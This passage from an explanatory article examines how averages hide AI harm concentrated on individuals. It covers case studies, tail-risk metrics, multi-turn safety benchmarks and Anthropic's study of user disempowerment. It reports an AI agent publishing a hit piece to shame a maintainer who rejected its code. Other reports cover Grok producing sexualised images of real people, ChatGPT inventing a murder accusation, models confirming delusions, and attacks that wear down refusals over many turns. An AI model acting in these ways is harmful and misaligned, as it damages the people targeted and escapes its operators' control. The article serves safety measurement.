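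On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the suspension to continue until a hearing on 6 May and gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. OpenAI had argued that barring someone from the whole platform would also block lawful speech. Volokh agreed that the procedure raised serious free speech concerns, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and could not argue his side. Press coverage appears to stop at this order, so the outcome of the May hearing is unclear.

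A harm rate might have missed most of the reports, because a grader that read one on its own could take it for a man's overwrought reflections on a breakup. On 31 December the man allegedly had ChatGPT convert a sentence into Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The sentence stated that Doe had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. He sent the code to Doe and her family and told them to have an AI decode it. She took it as a death threat, but a grader would have seen a request to reformat one ambiguous sentence.

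Even if a grader had caught every report, the rate would hardly have changed. OpenAI's harassment rate for the newer GPT-5.4 amounts to 6,340 responses in every ten million, and the reports would have added only a few dozen over several months.

### Scott Shambaugh

A single article harmed Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent (a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text) offered the project a small code change. Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

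The agent then published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and posted a link to it under his decision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his website, The Shamblog, Shambaugh described the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology. It was still approaching other projects and blogging about them when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the affair in a 2026 post, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

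It is not clear that any AI company knew what the agent was doing. The agent ran on software called OpenClaw. Its anonymous operator eventually came forward, and Longterm Wiki's summary of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which covers the fourth part of Shambaugh's account, describes a barely supervised agent that used models from several providers. So each provider may have seen only part of the agent's activity. According to the personal blog Jonas' Corner, the operator denied ordering the attack and claimed only to have given the agent a "soul", apparently a description of its character, and let it run.

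The article was public, but people disagree about how far the agent acted on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an article unprompted, but pointed out that its owner could just as easily have told it to. Commenters on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026) made the same objection. The operator's denial is only weak evidence that the agent acted on its own, because an anonymous person has an obvious reason to deny ordering an attack.

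One of Schneier's commenters describes a second incident, in which Ars Technica retracted its article about the affair because the writer had used a chatbot to look for quotations from Shambaugh and the chatbot made some up. If that is right, two unrelated AI systems wrote false or hostile things about the same man in one month, and no company's records would connect them.

The article would add at most one failure to a harm rate, and a grader might pass it as harsh criticism of a public decision. A single article would not stand out in a top share either. Any damage it did came from being published where future employers could find it by searching his name.

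### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen of Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, and as far as anyone knows ChatGPT made the accusation only to him. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the privacy organisation filed with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, points out that the answer had his home town and the number of his sons right. The gap between the boys' ages was also close to the real one.

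Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb accepts that the newer version, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story.

The complaint quotes the answer in full and cites a permanent link to the conversation, so this is one of the better-documented cases. The extent of the harm is much less certain. Holmen told the BBC that his greatest fear was that somebody could read the answer and believe it, but there is no evidence that anybody else received it. The share of answers about Holmen that accuse him of a crime, which is a conditional rate, would show how likely other people who asked about him were to receive such an answer. Nobody appears to have measured it while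 the old version was running.

heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions cases similar to his, including one that involved a journalist. It also explains that the error is hard to correct because the model may not store the false statement anywhere a developer could edit, so the developer can only block certain answers.

A grader looking for threats or abuse would probably have passed the answer, because it was a calm reply to an ordinary question. To fail it, the grader would have had to know that Holmen had committed no crime, which is difficult to check for someone who has never been in the news.

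### Grok's edited images

In all five cases, the average could have looked good while one person suffered. At the end of December 2025, however, Grok harmed so many people that the average itself was alarming. X users found that they could reply to a photograph of a real person and have Grok edit it to show the person undressed or in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and tightened the rules again the following week.

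In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

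The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had already been in a court dispute with Musk, found that 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, looked for images of people in minimal clothing for its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

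| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | Not given |

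Different definitions explain at least some of the gap between 41% and 65%. The Times counted only women and described its figure as conservative, while the Center counted everyone and included swimwear. In AI Forensics' data, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which puts women in minimal clothing at about 43% of all the images, close to the Times figure. The gap is too large to be chance, because the sampling error on a random 20,000 images is less than one percentage point.

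The Center also estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. This figure is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Both main estimates relied on AI to label most of the images, and neither establishes how many were abusive. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Someone who edited their own photo to put themselves in a bikini as a joke would count the same as someone whose stalker made the edit.

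Both estimates count images but not the people in them, which is their biggest gap for comparing people's experiences. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the Center's figure to 190 images a minute, which conveys the scale but still doesn't count people. The 1.8 million images in the Times estimate could show 1.8 million women once each, or 18,000 women 100 times each. Conger and colleagues report only that some of the women were influencers, musicians or actresses and that others seemed to be ordinary users of X.

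Researchers have counted the people shown on MrDeepFakes, a website for fake sexual videos of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals, or about 11 each. With the same average per person, Grok's 1.8 million images would show roughly 160,000 women. There is no particular reason to expect the same average, since making a fake video took more effort than prompting Grok by replying to a photograph. An average also doesn't show how many videos depicted any one person.

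At least one woman appears to have been the subject of many images. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her, some of which she said showed her as a minor. In Nolan (2026), *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex*, she says that users made more images the more she spoke out, and that people were still making them through Grok's separate app and website after X introduced restrictions. The article does not give the number of images.

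Analysts could probably have used the existing data to find people whom Grok had depicted many times. The Center sampled about one in every 230 images, so someone depicted 1,000 times would appear in its sample about four times on average, with a 93% chance of appearing at least twice. The Times examined about one image in eight, enough to pick up people depicted far less often. But analysts would have had to compare the faces or trace each image back to the original photograph, and neither the Center nor the Times designed its estimate for that.

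### How often this happens

A harm rate can be calculated only for the image wave, because the accounts of the other five cases don't state how many responses the model gave over the same period. The 7,000 images in the Wyoming complaint equal about 0.16% of the 4.4 million that Grok posted during the wave, but this percentage is not a harm rate, since the stepfather may have made the images privately and over a different period.

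The cases show that a deployed model can seriously harm one person, but not how often it happens, because there is no total and there has been no systematic search for victims. The number of known cases cannot be used to estimate the frequency either, because of how they came to light.

| Target | Harmful outputs | Who requested them | How the target found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Stancil | Hundreds, by his count | Hundreds of X users | Grok posted them publicly |
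| Jane Doe 4 | About 7,000, allegedly | Her stepfather | Police investigated him |
| Jane Doe | Dozens, allegedly | Her ex-boyfriend | He sent them to her |
| Scott Shambaugh | One article | Nobody, according to the operator | The agent posted a link |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | One answer | Holmen himself | He asked about himself |

In every case in the table, the target learned what the model had produced and could tell that an AI was involved. A table like this would miss a woman whose ex-boyfriend passes off a chatbot's text as his own, or one whose stepfather never comes to police attention. People with a following, a lawyer or an unusual story are also more likely to get publicity. Shambaugh's case drew attention partly because it seemed to be the first of its kind, and a similar article might not make the news once there have been many.

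The same problem makes it risky to compare companies by their known cases. Grok accounts for two of the five cases and the image wave. Its safeguards may well have been weaker, as the stepfather reportedly found. But Grok also posts many of its answers in public, where victims and journalists can count them, while harmful text from a private conversation stays hidden until somebody sends it on.

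## Metrics for the worst outputs

A low average can hide serious harm, so a developer might look only at the worst outcomes. Banks and insurers already do this, because a portfolio with a good average return can still lose a ruinous amount on a few days a year. They often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average severity of a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

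To calculate CVaR over the worst share α of n scores, sort the scores from worst to best, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ, and average the first k of them, where k = αn:

CVaR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and a grader scores each response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severely harmful). Model X scores 0.05 on every prompt. Model Y scores 0 on 95 prompts and 1 on the other five.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
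|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0 |

CVaR depends on the share of prompts it covers. Over the worst 100% of prompts, it equals the average of all scores, and over the worst 1% of this test, it is the single worst score.

A percentile is simpler, but it shows only where the tail begins. Ninety-five of Y's scores are 0, so its 95th percentile is 0 and Y looks safer than X. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, reports seven percentiles, up to the 99th, alongside the usual share of harmful responses. This makes a jump like Y's harder to miss, although only seven of the paper's 700 test prompts lie beyond the 99th percentile.

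Some papers define CVaR as the average of all scores at or above a percentile, which gives a misleading result when many scores are tied at that percentile. All 100 of Y's scores are at or above its 95th percentile of 0, so this formula gives 0.05, the same as for X. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by defining CVaR as the average over the worst α% of outcomes.

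### CVaR on real models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models graded each response from 0 to 1 on four dimensions of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethics and epistemic unreliability, which covers factually unsound answers.

A formula combines the three graders' scores into a number between their average and the highest of them, so that one alarmed grader counts for more than in a plain average. If two graders gave 0 and the third gave 0.9, the combined score would be 0.68 instead of 0.3. The four dimensions then go into a single harm score:

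H = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − F)(1 − E)(1 − K)

H is calculated with the formula for the chance that at least one of four independent failures happens, though Abhishek and colleagues treat it only as a scoring rule. A response that scores 0.3 on all four dimensions gets the same H, 0.76, as one that scores 0.76 on one dimension and 0 on the rest. Finally, they convert H into a risk score, −ln(1 − H), which stretches the top of the scale, so raising H from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much to the risk score as raising it from 0 to 0.9.

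The table gives five of the eleven models. The last column is 5% of the CVaR divided by the average.

| Model | Average risk | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total risk in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

The safer a model was on average, the more of its remaining risk came from a few prompts. If that holds generally, an average describes a model's harm less accurately as models get safer.

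According to the paper's abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the paper's tables contain no such pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the closest averages, and their tail scores (CVaR) differ by only 8%. Wherever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as high. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of by average swaps only Sonnet and Gemini, and the margins of error on their CVaR scores overlap. The paper's example of a changed decision involves two models that rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

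For these eleven models, CVaR added very little to the ranking by average. The hypothetical models X and Y show that it can add more, but only a real pair like them would show that this matters in practice.

The size of the gaps also depends on the stretched scale. In the table, Llama 3.1 405B's CVaR is five times Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but on the plain 0 to 1 scale the two values are 0.998 and 0.77.

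Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A refusal gets a low risk score, so a model that refused everything would appear very safe. The prompts are mostly in English and reflect Western concerns. Each model answered each prompt once, so the test would usually miss a bad answer that a model gives one time in ten. The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 responses, so the margin of error is wide. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% range runs from 6.9 to 10.2.

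Two of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. Leaving out either grader reversed the order of 3 of the 55 pairs of models, so favouritism probably had little effect on the ranking.

### Three deployment risks

A test of 901 prompts will almost certainly miss a failure that happens on one request in a million. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from each request's elicitation probability, or how often it produces the unwanted behaviour. For n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define three risks:

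- Worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose probability is above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response if the model answers each request once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a harmful response. Then suppose one request has a 60% chance instead.

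| Measure | All requests at 0.1% | One request at 60%, the rest at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.1% | 60% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 85% |

The aggregate risk is high even when no single request is dangerous, because small chances add up. This metric suits failures so serious that even one is unacceptable. It is much less useful for harms like harassment, because a large deployment is almost certain to produce at least one case. In the example deployment, with 1,000 harmful responses expected in a day, the aggregate risk is practically 100% no matter who is harmed.

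### Forecasting from a small test

All three risks depend heavily on the few most dangerous requests, which a small test is unlikely to contain. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues apply it to elicitation probabilities.

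They first turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. They then look at S, the share of requests with a higher score than ψ. Among the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of S falls in a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

The method fits the line ln S = ax + b to the ten highest scores in the test, where S is the fraction of requests that score above x, and extends the line to higher scores. Setting S to 1/n gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one request in n should exceed. That score can then be converted back into a probability.

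The theory partly supports the straight line. The highest values from many distributions follow one of three shapes, and the line is right for the Gumbel shape. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel shape here, but they don't prove it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the fitted line puts p at 0.1% or more for the riskiest one in 100 and at 1% or more for the riskiest one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in rarity divides −ln p by the same factor, here 1.5.

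| One request in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

No request in this test was likely to produce a harmful response. But according to the forecast, a deployment of a million requests would probably include one with about a 25% chance of producing a harmful response.

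To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests on each of 19 forbidden topics. They forecast the risks from 100 to 1,000 of the requests and compared the forecasts with what they measured on larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Converted from their logarithmic errors, the average errors were:

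| Risk | Extreme value forecast wrong by a factor of | Bell curve wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

For worst-query risk, 72% of the extreme value forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% did when the test had 900 requests and the deployment 90,000. The average error was a factor of 47, so the 28% of all forecasts outside that range must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so the average gap between the forecast and the true value was still less than two percentage points.

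The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The extreme value forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve forecasts.

These conditions were favourable because the same model had written all the requests on a topic from the same instructions, so the small sets resembled the large ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real prompts from WildChat that carried a "toxic" label, and scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested.

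The paper gives two explanations for the forecast errors. The true relationship may be a curve, so extending a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. Or the deployment may contain a rare kind of request that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low. In one of the paper's experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 almost always had at least one, and no line fitted to the milder prompts could predict how well the attacks would work. A test of ordinary requests could miss a harassment campaign for the same reason.

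Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until the line fits, instead of changing the forecasting method. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by moving the bad behaviour later in its response.

### Importance sampling

Forecasts like these need an elicitation probability for every test request, and measuring small probabilities requires sampling a great many responses. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, but that calculation leaves out responses that express the same content in other words.

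*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it samples only one response per request. With one response per request, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Some of these could be false alarms, since a grader that wrongly flagged 1 response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. But the same grader flagged responses to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so its error rate was probably much lower than 1 in 10,000.

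Taking 10,000 responses to every request is expensive. Importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events, needs far fewer. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately less safe version of the model, take k responses from it, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often:

estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum over all k responses of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives x, and q(x) is the probability that the less safe version does. The response's weight is p(x)/q(x).

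Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful response 1 time in 10,000, and the less safe version gives it half the time. Of 500 responses from the less safe version, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Adding up the weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's correct rate. If the 500 responses came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

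In tests, the method used a twentieth to a tenth as many responses as ordinary sampling to reach matching estimates, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained nothing harmful. The evidence is therefore weakest for requests with the rarest harms, where the method would be most useful.

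The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off if the two versions tend to give different harmful responses. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful response 1 time in 10,000, but the less safe version gives it only 1 time in a million. A sample of 500 responses from the less safe version will almost certainly miss it. If the sample does include it, that response gets a weight of 100, and its estimated risk is 20%, 2,000 times too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the less safe version with the original and choosing the blend that should give the steadiest estimates.

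Grading errors can also distort the estimate more than in ordinary sampling. In the example with 250 harmful responses, the harmless ones have an average weight of about 2, because the original model is twice as likely to give them. Wrongly flagging one as harmful adds about 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is forty times the true risk.

Another problem is that each estimate applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated risk on a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 in a trillion. A rewording that asked for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender" raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Someone determined to abuse a person can try many wordings, so the estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what they could get.

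They also used the estimates for 30% of the wordings to predict the worst-query risk on new ones, with good results. But they split the wordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts. The experiment didn't test whether the method works on new kinds of request.

Their version of importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. They tested it only on single requests, not on conversations.

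In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives very bad responses, using only the responses themselves. They start with random prompts, keep the ones that produce the worst responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as bad, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst 1 in 1,000. They measured overlong and repetitive responses, not abuse, and needed as few as 200 prompts for an estimate. Their prompts came from an artificial source, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially when they used a different one, so they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

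### A tail of outputs, not of people

All these methods look for the worst prompts or the worst responses. Harm that is severe only in total need not appear among either.

Suppose the 400 harmful responses about the woman in version B of the example deployment score 0.4 each, and the other 600 score 0.9 each. CVaR over the worst 500 responses is 0.9, and none of those 500 is about her. If the chatbot stopped producing abuse about her, CVaR would still be 0.9.

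Widening the tail to the worst 1,000 responses would include the 400 milder responses about her, but CVaR would not show that they are all about one person. It is calculated from scores alone, so it would be 0.70 even if those responses were about 400 different people.

The deployment risk metrics also miss harm concentrated on one person. Worst-query risk depends on the most dangerous request, which may not involve the person being targeted. Four hundred requests for mild insults about her would raise the behaviour frequency as much as 400 similar requests about different people. Importance sampling could give an accurate risk for each of those requests, but it would treat each as a separate case.

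A developer could instead add up the harm to each person and take CVaR over people, but would first have to work out which responses harmed the same person.

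## Metrics that count by conversation and by user

A developer's records already group responses by conversation and by account, so metrics can use these groups without any extra sorting.

One such metric is the share of conversations with at least one harmful response. If each response is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, a conversation of n responses contains at least one harmful response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.001, the risk grows quickly with length:

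| Responses in the conversation | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A person whose conversations with a model last 200 responses can face 36 times the risk of someone whose conversations with the same model last 5, even when the harm rate is the same for both.

### Why failures cluster

The formula assumes that one harmful response doesn't make another more likely, which is doubtful. A language model's input includes the conversation so far, so a harmful response becomes part of the input for the next one. The same user also continues the conversation, and may reword a request that was refused or ask for more after one that was answered.

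If failures cluster, a formula that assumes they are independent predicts too many failing conversations and too few failures in each. Suppose 1,000 conversations have 200 responses each, and 200 of the 200,000 responses are harmful. If the failures are independent, about 181 conversations contain at least one, and nearly all of those contain only one or two. If the failures come in runs of 20, the share of failing conversations drops from 18% to 1%, but the user in each of those 10 conversations receives 20 harmful responses.

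So this metric can improve while harm becomes more concentrated. In the example deployment, 1,000 conversations in version A contain a harmful response, compared with 601 in version C, which makes version C look 40% safer. The developer also needs to know the number of harmful responses in the worst conversation, which is one in version A and 400 in version C.

### Tests of whole conversations

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested whether models keep refusing when a user keeps asking. The study used one request for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the tested model played a user who never gave up, and the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled every response safe or unsafe.

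For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternative responses at each step and two follow-ups to each response, then examined every branch up to the sixth response. The number of branches doubles with every message, so they followed single paths for long conversations. They ran 2,500 of these for each model and request, with 51 responses in each.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st response | Safe at 6th | Safe at 51st |
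|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A test that stopped after one response would have scored these models between 85% and 100% safe. At the 51st response, between 56% and 85% of responses were unsafe, so at least that share of the long conversations contained an unsafe response. Most of the decline came within the first six responses, so even a fairly short test would have revealed the problem.

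If every response had the same chance of failing, the last three columns would match. Increasingly aggressive messages don't seem to explain the rising failure rate, because Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on. This suggests that the responses depended on the earlier exchanges as well as the latest message. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, a polite follow-up question can pursue the same harmful aim.

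They also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of repetition or the model's own earlier answers. The study covers two requests, three open models and one classifier, so it gives little idea of how common the problem is. Commercial models may hold up better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models at the time stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but does not give their length.

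Responses don't always get worse as a conversation goes on. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) simulated people experiencing addiction, anorexia, depression, psychosis, and thoughts of suicide or homicide. They started from 18 real cases and varied the person's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 wrote each user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how such a crisis develops from early signs to an acute stage.

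Four models gave 157,054 responses. Among the responses that weren't neutral, the share that helped the user increased from 52% at the first stage to 65% at the fourth. The later messages described the crisis more openly, which probably made it easier for the models to recognise.

Three of the four models did much worse at a fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios reached. The paper treats this as a failure in the most extreme crises, but the subject of homicide explains at least part of the drop. Gemma 3 27B, for example, did poorly throughout the homicide scenarios, giving helpful responses 38% of the time across all stages and 51% at the fifth.

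The design also misses much of what could build up over a conversation. Because GPT-5 had written the messages beforehand, a model that encouraged a delusion received the same next message as a model that questioned it. The grader, GPT-5-mini, judged each response without seeing the earlier conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues withheld it because a grader that had read a model's earlier mistakes might mark down a good later response.

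That is a sensible way to measure how well a model handles a particular message. However, agreeing with someone's suspicion about a neighbour for the thirtieth time is different from agreeing once, and this grader could not distinguish the two. Its input did contain a description of the scenario, including the expected harmful outcome, which may have made its grading stricter.

The grader marked 51,693 responses as harmful, an average of about six per conversation. That average could mean six in every conversation, or an unbroken run of harmful responses in about a third of conversations and none in the rest. Grouping the same labels by conversation would show how the harmful responses were distributed.

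### Harm that no single response contains

A conversation can be harmful even when each exchange in it looks acceptable. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this Conversational Risk Accumulation and introduce a benchmark for it with 1,200 conversations of eight requests each. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless but on matching topics.

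In the harmful conversations, the user asks for a forbidden procedure in innocent-looking pieces, gradually wears down the model's refusals, or collects minor facts that together expose a person.

Mishra and colleagues report how often a detector gives a random harmful conversation a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The table compares three detectors on the 240 conversations set aside for testing.

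| Detector | All conversations | Forbidden procedure in pieces | Worn-down refusals | Facts about a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift from the opening topic | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CRA-Net, a small trained network | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole conversation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drift detector was almost perfect on two kinds of conversation, but on the third, every harmless conversation drifted further than every harmful one. Combined, these results gave an overall score of 0.55, which looks like guesswork.

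The drift detector scores the conversation one turn at a time, but it measures only change of topic, not harm. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary grader would do if it read each response separately. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is more informative because it shows that a cheap model can recognise these conversations when it reads them in full.

The benchmark may simply be easy, since its conversations were generated from templates. Llama Guard 3 also scored close to 1 on a reworded version of the benchmark. It scored only 0.70 on attacks written by people, although another safety model, Qwen3Guard, still scored above 0.99.

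Conversation length can also make a detector look better than it is. In CoSafe, an older collection that Mishra and colleagues examined, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has one. A detector that only counted messages would get a perfect score. Their own benchmark avoids this by giving every conversation the same length.

False alarms remain a problem even for a good detector. With its threshold set to catch about 90% of harmful conversations, CRA-Net wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones, or one out of 120. At that rate, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms a day among the example deployment's 2 million conversations, far more than the number of harmful conversations.

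Mishra and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini too slow and expensive to protect users during a conversation, because it takes one to three seconds and costs about $0.0003 per conversation. But it is cheap enough for measurement, where nobody has to wait for the result. Reading all 2 million conversations would cost about $600 a day if they were as short as those in the benchmark.

### Real conversations, one at a time

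The largest study of this kind on production traffic comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgement or leading them to act against their own values. For example, a response that confirmed a delusion about a government plot would rate as severe. Anthropic's summary gives the severe rates:

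| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| The user's value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted out of line with their values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message Claude drafted may never return to say so.

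The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships and lifestyle didn't improve.

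Distorted beliefs usually grew during a conversation. A user would ask for confirmation of a suspicion, Claude would give it, and the user would build on the answer. In one group of conversations, this went on for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, until coincidences and technical glitches were being treated as evidence of an organised conspiracy. Distorted value judgements and actions more often stayed at the same level.

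In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A developer that relied on complaints would miss the people whose beliefs had changed most.

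Privacy rules allowed Sharma and colleagues to analyse only single transcripts, which is the main limit for measuring concentrated harm. They found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. Those conversations could come from 1,140 people, or from 100 people who had about eleven each.

Single transcripts also hide patterns that develop slowly. The study's scale gives its most severe rating for actions only when a user "outsources many decisions and actions across domains". If someone asked Claude to make one decision in each of fifty conversations, every conversation might get a mild rating. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and suggests studying users over time.

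The study would not help the teacher from the earlier example either, because an initial filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

### What builds up between conversations

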